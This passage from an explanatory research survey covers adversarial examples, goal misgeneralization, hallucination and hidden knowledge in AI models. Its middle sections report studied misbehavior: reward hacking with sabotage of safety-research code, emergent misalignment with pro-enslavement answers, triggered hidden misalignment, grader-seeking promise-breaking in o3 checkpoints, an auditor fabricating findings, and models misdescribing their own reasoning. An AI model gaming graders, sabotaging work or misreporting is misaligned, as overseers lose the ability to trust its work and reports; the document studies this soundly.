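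Nakkiran also produced the failure with data that had no subtle features to exploit. The network had to tell nearly black squares from nearly white ones, and some of the training labels were wrong. When it was trained until it fit almost every label, including the wrong ones, a tiny alteration changed its classification of almost every test square. Stopping training early gave a robust classifier. This failure is close to an ordinary bug because it has a known cause and a simple fix.

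Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that fixing the bugs would not be enough while models also relied on fragile features. They said they had never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. Their claim is more modest than the original paper's title, which many readers had taken literally.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) later objected, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts tied to one way of training than to real features. They found these features much less useful to models that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of an image.

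### Two weaknesses with different repairs

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment and got scores of 62.0 and 33.4 percent. They then measured how common each kind of adversarial example is. They attacked one classifier and ran the altered pictures through four others that differed only in their random starting points. If the predictions of those four hardly changed, the attack had probably exploited a bug in the first classifier.

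By the loosest threshold, 64 percent of successful attacks were bugs when each pixel could change by at most 1/255 of its range. That share fell to 0.2 percent when the limit was 8/255. Bugs were also easier to undo. Small random crops, rotations and similar changes restored the original label for about 86 percent of the examples built to fool a single classifier, but for fewer than 5 percent of standard adversarial examples.

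Crawford and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimization, a training method that favors solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm. It cut the share of bugs at the weakest attack strength from 64 to 28 percent, but the fragile features were as easy to manipulate as before. Adversarial training helped with both weaknesses. For image classifiers, then, "bug" and "feature" describe different failures, and a developer needs to know which one an attack has exploited.

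Researchers still disagree about what causes adversarial vulnerability. One proposal is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features must overlap, much as the keys do in model editing. An attacker can then make small changes to many unrelated features, which add up through the overlaps to a large change in the feature being targeted. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, showed in small artificial networks that overlap is enough to cause the vulnerability, but they don't consider it the only cause.

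Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, think the main cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network's features overlap. In small networks, more overlap generally made attacks more effective, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. In a real image classifier, they could test only the effect of adversarial training, using an indirect measure of overlap. If they are right, any patch that removes the weakness will also reduce what the network can represent, because overlap is how it fits in so many features.

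## Misgeneralization: a wrong rule learned in training

The image classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues studied had learned patterns that predicted the label but weren't the ones people use. Researchers who speak of *misgeneralization* see many other errors the same way, as cases where the model competently follows a rule that scored well in training but gives wrong results in a new situation.

### The coin at the end of the level

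The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play it, with 10 points for reaching the coin as the only reward. The computer-generated levels varied widely, but the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents still dodged the enemies but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

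The rules "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favor whichever rule is easier to learn, and running right appears to have been easier.

A replication, *CoinRun* (2023), shows that a success rate can be misleading, because an agent can run into the coin by accident on its way to the end of the level. Its standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the moved coin 59.13 percent of the time, but a baseline agent got it 55.50 percent of the time. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

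Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary breakdown, in which the agent dies or gets stuck. Their formal definition compares two explanations of a recorded path, τ. Under the "agent" explanation, the moves aim at some goal. Under the "device" explanation, they come from a fixed set of responses with no goal behind them. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward is low and

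p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ)

One test of this method used a small grid where any square could be the goal. When a player walked to the place where the goal had been during training, the calculation gave the agent explanation a probability of 0.9999. When a player got stuck after its starting point changed, the probability was 0.07. The method requires a list of possible goals, so the calculation quickly becomes impractical in complex environments.

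The fix was to include training levels in which the two rules earned different rewards. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level was enough for the agent to learn to find coins anywhere.

Agents in mazes needed more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, then trained others with the cheese placed within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept heading for the corner until the region was quite large, even though this rule no longer worked perfectly in training. The success with 2 percent of CoinRun levels is therefore a poor guide to how much variety another task needs.

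### Insecure code and general misbehavior

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a stranger case in language models. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

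They also trained models on two control datasets, one of secure code and one of insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. Neither dataset produced the effect, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

The second control is more informative because it changed only the request and left the assistant's code as bad as before. Bad code alone did not cause the misbehavior. Plausibly, the original examples moved the model toward the character of an assistant that would harm an unsuspecting user, and such an assistant would behave badly elsewhere too. The model learned something broader than the rule "put security holes in code", which would have fitted the examples just as well.

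### Changing what a bad example teaches

If the request affects what a model learns from an answer, developers can change the request to influence what it learns. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted behavior, then leave it out after training. Daniel Tan and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with training answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. The instruction already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its usual language.

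Anthropic applied the method to *reward hacking*, scoring well on the training signal without doing what the designers wanted. A coding model might make a program exit early in a way that the testing software records as a pass. In a November 2025 study, Anthropic's researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable to them. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to do worse on tests for very different kinds of misbehavior. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat, but some of the misbehavior remained when it worked as an agent.

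The researchers then repeated the training with prompts that presented the cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated on more than 99 percent of the tasks, but the other misbehavior fell by 75 to 90 percent. Inoculation changed what the model learned from cheating but did not stop it, so a developer who wants working code still has to close the loopholes.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment "behind contextual triggers". A model with such triggers would pass ordinary tests but misbehave when its input contained the right cue. An inoculated model might have learned to misbehave only under instructions like those in its training prompts, which is better than misbehaving everywhere, but it would still have learned something bad.

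### Facts the model never learned

Training can produce false statements in a similar way. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on questions with correct answers. If the model learned an answer in pretraining, the example fits two rules, "give the answer you learned" and "produce something that looks like an answer". If it didn't, the example fits only the second rule. An entirely accurate dataset could therefore teach a model to assert things it hasn't learned. Such a dataset would be worse in this respect than the CoinRun levels, which fit both the right rule and the wrong one, because some of its examples fit only the wrong rule.

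Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested the idea in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They fine-tuned models on sets of questions, varying the share that introduced facts the model didn't know, then tested the models without giving them documents to consult. The models learned the examples with new facts much more slowly than the others. As they learned them, their tendency to hallucinate, here meaning to answer incorrectly, rose linearly. Gekhman and colleagues focused on how well the models could still use what they already knew, so the harm went beyond the new facts.

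The result suggests leaving unfamiliar facts out of the fine-tuning data, or stopping training before the model learns them. *Gradual Learning* (2024) describes findings that support leaving them out. Fine-tuning a model on facts it would probably get right improved its accuracy on test questions more than using all the data.

Later studies disagree somewhat about what the model learns. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarizes two of them. Katie Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions by imitating the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in training. This fits the idea of a learned habit and suggests an easy fix, which is to pair those examples with "I don't know" instead. Sun and colleagues found that the words of a newly learned answer became more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This looks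 more like particular words leaking into the wrong places than a habit of bluffing.

The two explanations predict different mistakes, though both could be true. If words from the new training data leak into answers, the wrong answers should often be names from that data, whereas a model that has learned to guess could give any plausible answer. The 2025 study also notes that most earlier experiments mixed several kinds of knowledge and tested models without documents, so their results are weaker evidence about models that use retrieval. Fine-tuning is not the only stage that could teach a model to guess, since scoring that rewards guessing encourages the same habit.

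### Copying a hint

Reinforcement learning can also make a model give false answers even when it rewards only correct ones. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) gave a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, multiple-choice arithmetic problems such as (36 + 22) × 6. Each prompt included a hint, such as "Another person suggested D." The model earned its reward for choosing the right answer, whether or not that answer matched the hint.

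The researchers varied how often the hints were correct, from 10 to 90 percent. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every incorrect hint in a separate test. When half the hints were wrong, a model that did the arithmetic correctly would have scored far higher than one that copied them. But copying was apparently easier for such a small model to learn, and it beat picking one of four options at random.

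Soubki and colleagues call a trait that spreads in this way a hitchhiker, because the reward doesn't target it. They describe its spread with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that anyone can judge from the output alone, the equation is

change in T = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is the trait's score for an output, for example 1 if the answer follows the hint and 0 if it doesn't. T is the average of s over all the model's outputs. The weight ω is the output's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive when outputs with the trait tend to gain probability.

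Suppose 40 percent of a model's answers follow the hint, and one training step makes each of those answers 1.2 times as likely. The average of ω × s is then 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. The average of ω is always 1, so the covariance of ω and s is 0.48 − 1 × 0.4 = 0.08, which equals the rise in hint-following from 40 to 48 percent.

The equation is true of any training step, but it doesn't explain why the step favored those answers. The experiments tested whether researchers could estimate the covariance well enough from a limited sample of outputs, and their estimates closely tracked the changes they measured. Developers could use the same calculation to watch for unwanted traits during training, but only for traits they had thought to score.

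### Models that aim to please the grader

A model that copies hints answers wrongly whenever the hint is wrong, so a developer can train this rule away by including enough wrong hints. A rule such as "do whatever the grader will reward" is much harder to train away, because a model that follows it well gets full marks on every training task.

Alexander Meinke of Apollo Research, a group that studies deception and related risks in AI, calls this *reward-seeking* and distinguishes it from reward hacking. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) defines a reward-seeking model as one that reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. Such a model may behave exactly as intended. For instance, it may see that it could cheat on some software tests, but solve the problem honestly because it concludes that a grader would probably notice. Reward hacking can also occur without reward-seeking.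 The agent in a well-known boat-racing game hacked its reward by spinning in circles to collect points, but it had no concept of a grader.

Since a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one can produce identical outputs, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what a model believed about its grader and watched whether its behavior changed too:

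1. They wrote a large set of artificial documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. A second set stated the reverse.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking a promise it had made to a supervisor.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise. The larger the difference in the grader's favor, the more the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader.

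They didn't simply put the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognize a test.

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. An earlier version broke the promise 40 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24 percent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

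The trend was similar for matters as neutral as coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the documents set two parties other than the grader against each other, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later versions had just become more responsive to the documents in general.

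The effect may not be universal. In December 2026, vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that it did not replicate on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, including their training, so this doesn't refute the original result. But it does mean that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, and researchers need to find out when it does.

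### Why variety may not be enough

More varied training might do harm when the wrong rule is to seek reward, although CoinRun made it look like the natural fix for misgeneralization. Højmark and colleagues point out that adding new tasks helps only if the wrong rule scores worse than the intended one on some of them. If a model correctly predicts what the grader will reward, the wrong rule won't score worse on any task.

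*Physics of RL*, a mathematical sketch of the problem, describes a model that can solve each training task either with a trick specific to that task or by reasoning about the reward. Success with a trick strengthens mainly that trick, while success through reasoning about the reward can carry over to every other task. As developers add tasks, the model gets more practice at the general strategy. In simulations with enough variety in the tasks, reward-seeking came to dominate even when it was rare at the start.

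The result depends on assumptions, some of which are unrealistic by the sketch's own account. Reasoning about the reward has to give the model some advantage on average and transfer between tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. A commenter objected that knowledge of arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. If honest skills generalize just as widely, training on varied tasks should strengthen them too.

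In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research aim to test such arguments with measurements. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it on several training setups.

Varied training can still help, despite the arguments about reward-seeking. A few CoinRun levels with a moved coin worked because the wrong rule lost points on them. To correct a rule that tracks the grader itself, developers have to give the model cases where the grader's judgment differs from their intentions and reward the intended behavior, which amounts to changing the grader. But a model that detects the change can learn what the new grader rewards.

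### Inspecting what a model learned

If scores can't show which of two rules a model learned, developers can look for the rule directly. For example, they can have another AI model question it in many situations and report any hidden tendencies. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small Anthropic model, Haiku 4.5, to do this. They planted a hidden behavior in each target model through its instructions, so they knew what the auditor should find.

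The auditor then also learned a wrong rule. Rosu and Wang first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, and then for success on targets with a planted behavior. Under these rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it had not established. They switched to a judge that compared two investigations of the same target, which was harder to exploit. They also mixed in targets with no hidden behavior, which kept false alarms low. The small auditor ultimately scored 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the more capable Opus 4.6.

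So the auditor itself needed both a changed reward and more varied training. It also worked on targets that had acquired their hidden behavior through fine-tuning instead of instructions, which is closer to the real problem. But when training produces a rule that nobody planted, researchers have no known answer to check the auditor's report against.

### Is there a single rule to find?

A researcher who explains an error as misgeneralization has to name the rule that the model followed, which assumes that there is one. Even the CoinRun agent gives some reason to doubt this. It had two parts, an "actor" that chose the moves and a "critic" that estimated future reward and whose estimates guided the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall at the end of the level, and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.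 If the actor had learned the same rule, it should have stopped at the wall. But when the researchers made the wall passable, the actor ran straight through it in all 114 trials. The critic had learned something like "reach the wall", while the actor had learned something like "keep moving right", even though both were trained with the same coin.

Language models are far more complicated. The model that Betley and colleagues tested gave acceptable answers to most of their questions, so it had not simply become malicious. Højmark and colleagues say that a model may reason about graders when it works as an agent but rely on other habits in ordinary chat, so they measure reward-seeking for a given kind of task instead of treating it as a fixed trait. Many failures follow no consistent goal.

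Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, proposes describing models in terms of many small cognitive patterns, each active in certain contexts. The term comes from *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, which defines a cognitive pattern as a "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". In one example, a robot grabs trash when it detects some near the center of its view, without any overall aim of keeping the place clean. Training strengthens some patterns and weakens others. Betley thinks the language researchers now use for models is holding alignment science back, and that a better language would match what training does.

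A defender of the misgeneralization framing can accept most of this. The framing's main claim is that training selected the behavior behind an error, and training can select many partial rules as easily as one. The Price equation requires only a score for each output, so it applies even to a trait that appears in a fifth of the answers. The fix doesn't depend on a single goal either. Moving the coin in some levels changed the agent's behavior even though its two parts had learned different rules.

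But the more rules a researcher allows, the easier it is to find one that fits any set of errors after the fact. A proposed rule is useful only if it predicts what the model will do in an untried case, as "keep moving right" did at the passable wall. For an invented opinion like *Varghese*, a researcher could give a model two citations, an oddly formatted one to a real decision and a perfectly formatted one to a nonexistent decision, along with the means to check both. A model that had learned "write what looks like a citation" should tend to choose the second.

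## Do models hold the right answer when they give a wrong one?

Anyone who calls an error a slip or a lie expects the model to have the right answer somewhere. Rephrasing the question should then correct a slip, and removing the reason for lying should stop a lie. Calling the error a bug suggests the same if the faulty part is the one that retrieves stored facts. Calling it a confabulation or a guess implies that the model doesn't have the right answer. Asking again should then produce more inventions and perhaps a right answer by luck, and the best available answer would be "I don't know".

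The remaining framings make less specific predictions. If chatbots are as indifferent to truth as Hicks, Humphries and Slater believe, nothing inside them should separate true answers from false ones. If models misgeneralize, they have learned a rule that gives right answers in some cases and wrong ones in others. "Hallucination" in its technical sense predicts nothing here, because it only describes how an output relates to its source.

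In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated errors a model makes when it lacks the necessary knowledge from errors it makes despite having it. They found that the second kind was common across models and datasets.

### Asking the same question thirty ways

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, ran a re-elicitation test on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The questions came from SimpleQA and TriviaQA, a collection of trivia, and the models had to answer from memory. For each question that a model got wrong in its original wording, the researchers did the following:

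1. They prepared 30 rewordings that meant the same and gave no hints.
2. They combined the rewordings with three instructions, such as to output only the answer, and five settings for how randomly the software picks tokens.
3. They called the error recoverable if any combination produced the right answer.
4. If none did, they checked whether the model had ever expressed uncertainty, and labeled the error accordingly.

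They then repeated the labeling with a fourth instruction, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The labels changed little after about ten rewordings, and the shares below are based on ten.

Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The last two rows of the table cover methods that rely on a model's uncertainty, and give the percentage of flagged errors that the methods corrected.

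| | Recoverable | Never recovered | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong answers | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Share when invited to say "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |
| Corrected | 29.5% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Corrected, labels with the invitation | 30.4% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The label therefore predicts which errors such methods can fix. Methods that bring in outside knowledge did better on the errors that rewording never fixed, but still corrected only about 20 percent of them. Kim and colleagues suggest that success depends on whether the added material supplies the missing fact.

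When the models were invited to express doubt, most of the never-recovered errors moved into the last column. One "I don't know" across all the attempts was enough to earn that label, so the models were not reliably admitting ignorance. But when invited, even these small models could often express the kind of doubt missing from ChatGPT's answers about *Varghese*.

### The same word for opposite errors

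Kim and colleagues call the recoverable errors "semantic illusions", after mistakes like the one about Moses and the Ark. They reserve "confabulation" for wrong answers that the model gives without expressing doubt and that no rewording, instruction or setting corrects.

This conflicts with Farquhar and colleagues' definition, in which a confabulation varies arbitrarily. In their example of the drug sotorasib, the right answer appeared in some attempts, so Kim and colleagues would call the wrong answers semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues can also classify a confident wrong answer that never varies as a confabulation, which Farquhar and colleagues' definition rules out.

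A developer who reads that confabulations are hard to correct needs to know how the source defines "confabulation". Retrieval may be necessary when an answer is wrong however the question is worded, whereas a method that uses fewer resources might correct the sotorasib error.

### A slip, a weak memory or a lucky guess

The 62 percent looks like good news for the misfire picture, but one right answer among many attempts is a low bar. Ten rewordings, three instructions and five settings make 150 combinations. If a model has a chance p of guessing right each time, and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one right answer in n attempts is

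1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A model that guesses a birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right on each attempt. Over 150 attempts, it has about a 34 percent chance of guessing the right date at least once, in which case its error would count as recoverable.

The share of rewordings that a model answers correctly is more informative. Among recoverable questions, the median share was 0.17 for Gemma and 0.13 for Llama, or about five and four rewordings out of 30. A process that is right nine times in ten and happened to slip on the original wording should get most of the other wordings right, but both models got most rewordings of the typical recoverable question wrong.

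Guessing among a few plausible candidates would produce four or five correct answers in 30, though blind guessing among hundreds of dates would not. A model that has learned only that someone is an athlete, and picks at random among six sports, is right 17 percent of the time. The share of correct answers alone doesn't show whether the model is guessing this way or has a weak memory, in which it has learned the fact but usually gives a different answer.

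Training offers one way to tell whether a model lacks the right answer or holds it but gives a wrong one. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded three small models for correct answers to factual questions, then tested them on other questions. They removed any test question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the models could not have learned the answers there. Before training, they sampled 128 answers to each test question to see how often the right one came up.

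Training corrected about 52 percent of the errors for which the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples. Those frequencies, 7 to 12.5 percent, are slightly below the median shares that Kim and colleagues found. When the right answer had never appeared, training corrected only 6 to 13 percent of the errors. This is good evidence that many right answers that appear infrequently are weak memories, although training might also have made the models better at educated guesses. On SimpleQA, where the models had rarely been right before training, it brought no meaningful gain.

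Another approach is to give the model a hint. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, supplied the first token of the right answer and let the model continue. Across 16 open models with up to 72 billion weights, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens.

The hint reveals part of the answer. Someone who has forgotten a capital city may guess it from the opening letters without remembering it. Sok and colleagues therefore compared right openings with wrong ones that suited the same type of answer and that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the right openings more confidently, which suggests that they held some information about the right answer. However, they rarely produced those openings without the hint, because they assigned higher probability to wrong ones.

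### Answers that never come out

If a model can recognize answers that it doesn't produce, its internal states may reveal them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such hidden knowledge in three models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They used about 1,700 questions whose answers are hard to guess: a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author.

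For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the right one if it was missing. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state and estimates whether an answer is correct. The probe learned from other questions, so it could not simply memorize the test answers. Their measure of knowledge is

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher ÷ all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

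One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76 percent. The list contained two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model gave the right answer a higher probability in three of them, so K was 3/8. The probe ranked all eight pairs correctly, although the model never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts.

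On average, the probe found 40 percent more knowledge than the best measure based on the models' outputs. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama. This is evidence that something inside a model distinguishes truth from falsehood, even if the model often fails to use the distinction when it writes.

However, the probe found complete hidden knowledge in only a minority of the failures. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9 percent of the questions, the model never produced the right answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong one.

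The same experiment also suggests that many right answers are lucky guesses. Always choosing a right answer when the samples contained one would have scored 44.3 percent. Choosing with the probe scored 23.7 percent, little more than the 21.2 percent from taking the most likely token each time. Gekhman and colleagues think guessing could explain the right answers in the samples that the probe doesn't pick. A re-elicitation test that accepts any right answer would count those guesses as knowledge.

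Developers can also create hidden knowledge by accident. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered a model's score on open TriviaQA questions from 63.1 to 43.8 percent, while its accuracy on multiple-choice versions barely changed. Open answers had to match exactly, so some of the drop may come from correct answers that were worded unexpectedly. But the model still ranked the first token of the right answer near the top, which fits the idea that it lost access to the fact better than the idea that it lost the fact.

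### Empty shelves or lost keys

These experiments on hidden knowledge all used open models, most of them small. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) extended the question to models that were at the frontier in late 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Outsiders can't inspect these models' internal states, so the researchers relied on behavior.

The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text leading up to the fact and asked it to finish the sentence or answer a question. They called the fact "encoded" if more than half of eight gradable attempts at either task were right. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions without the article, two asking where Oasis played their first gig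 and two asking which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. Without "thinking" (extra reasoning before the answer), they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them. Thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that the reasoning models could not recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Because the questions required no multi-step deduction, Calderon and colleagues concluded that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has stored.

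The difference between encoding a fact and recalling it was clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited. It could directly recall 63.3 percent of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6 percent of the popular ones.

The definitions make this conclusion somewhat more likely. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at one of two tasks, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly, so weakness in one direction is enough for a stored fact to count as a recall failure. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts in the forward direction and 74 percent in reverse. Even in the forward direction, though, it failed to recall a substantial 17.1 percent. An article's opening may also help a model by narrowing the possible answers as well as by prompting recall.

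Rewording made no significant difference in any of 104 tests. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but both results can hold if rewording changes individual answers without improving overall accuracy. Rewording would then be like sampling another answer from the model's probabilities, rather than removing an obstacle as in Firestone's examples from psychology. Reversing the question or allowing time to think comes closer to changing the conditions under which the model answers.

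Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that thinking can bring out answers a model otherwise effectively can't reach, but that inventing facts along the way makes a false final answer more likely. Reasoning models may also miss some of the benefit because, according to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), they don't by default reason in the way that best recalls facts.

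Models are also more likely to have stored facts from Wikipedia, because its articles cover relatively prominent facts and developers probably give them priority in training. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested four frontier models, among others, on regional knowledge in the original language and in English. The models missed some facts in both languages, and these were concentrated in particular countries. The most plausible explanation is that the models lack this knowledge. For other facts the language mattered, and the frontier models scored 4.3 to 9.7 points higher on regional questions in the original language than in English.

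### A misfire in deciding to answer

A model can also misjudge whether it knows enough to answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (March 2025) described such a failure in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers broke the model's internal activity into features, patterns that respond to particular concepts, and traced how some features strengthen or suppress others.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" found that a group of "can't answer" features is on by default when a user asks the model a question. A familiar name activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball". Asked about Michael Batkin, a name it doesn't recognize, it says it can't find a record of him. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model said Batkin played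 chess.

The same thing can happen without interference. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. The full study, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, found that several "known answer" features were weakly active. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Karpathy's name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model had no reliable answer.

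This is the clearest mechanism for a misfire in the evidence so far, but the check misfired, not the recall of a paper. After the check failed, the model produced a plausible guess. Anthropic uses both metaphors, calling the failed check a "misfire" and the invention that follows confabulation. Repairing the check would turn such errors into "I don't know", but producing a correct title would require retrieval or better recall.

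The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to change the answers, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan.

A model may have the right answer available and still give a wrong one. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a model that picks the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but switches to a wrong one when an added statement suggests that the user will do something harmful with the answer. Removing the statement restores the correct choice, so the model is able to answer correctly. The lying framing also requires that the model represent the correct answer internally while giving the wrong one, which this result doesn't establish.

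### Skills made of rules of thumb

Models can also give wrong accounts of how they reached an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by combining two pathways. One estimates that the sum is near 92, and the other uses something like a memorized table to work out that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes carrying the 1, as children learn in school.

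*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models more generally as a "bag of heuristics". If that is right, a model may have no sound procedure to depart from when it makes an error. Suppose the rough estimate for 36 + 59 had been 88. The nearest number ending in 5 is 85, so combining the estimate with the last digit would have given a wrong answer even though both rules worked as usual.

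Rules of thumb can still be reliable in combination, and they can apply in unexpected contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in academic citations. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps the model predict the year 1995, because the journal's volume number plus 1959 gives the year. A model can thus get the year right by working it out from the volume number, without having memorized the citation. It could presumably do the same for an article that doesn't exist.

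Concepts can be patchy too. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. The researchers then measured how often a model that had given a correct definition failed to use the concept:

- When models had to decide whether an example fitted the concept, the failure rate was 0.55, on a scale where 1 means no better than chance. Since chance was 50 percent, this corresponds to about 27 percent wrong answers.
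- When they had to write an example of their own, the failure rate was 0.40, here simply the share of wrong answers.
- When they had to edit an example so that it did or did not fit, it was also 0.40.

GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked whether the word rhymed, it correctly answered no. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham Potemkin villages, and argue that no human misunderstanding would produce the same combination of answers.

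A defender of the misfire picture could argue that the model failed only at writing the rhyme, since it had the definition and could spot the mistake. Many people can define a sonnet and recognize a bad one without being able to write a good one. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples that they think anyone who understood the concept would get right, but an equivalent test of people would have made the comparison stronger.

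The results of their consistency test are harder to explain as trouble with writing. They had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate conversation whether what it had produced fit the concept. On the same scale, where 0 means no inconsistency and 1 is chance level, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. But o3-mini scored 0.03 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. Both are reasoning models, which suggests that extra computation can make a model's use of a concept more coherent. DeepSeek-R1 was still inaccurate, though, failing more than half of the editing tasks.

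A model may also hold only part of an answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested models on questions where documented accounts differ. The strongest models almost always recalled at least one account, but incomplete recall was the most common failure. The best open model recalled all the accounts for only 52.38 percent of the questions. A test that accepts any one account would have marked many of the incomplete answers correct.

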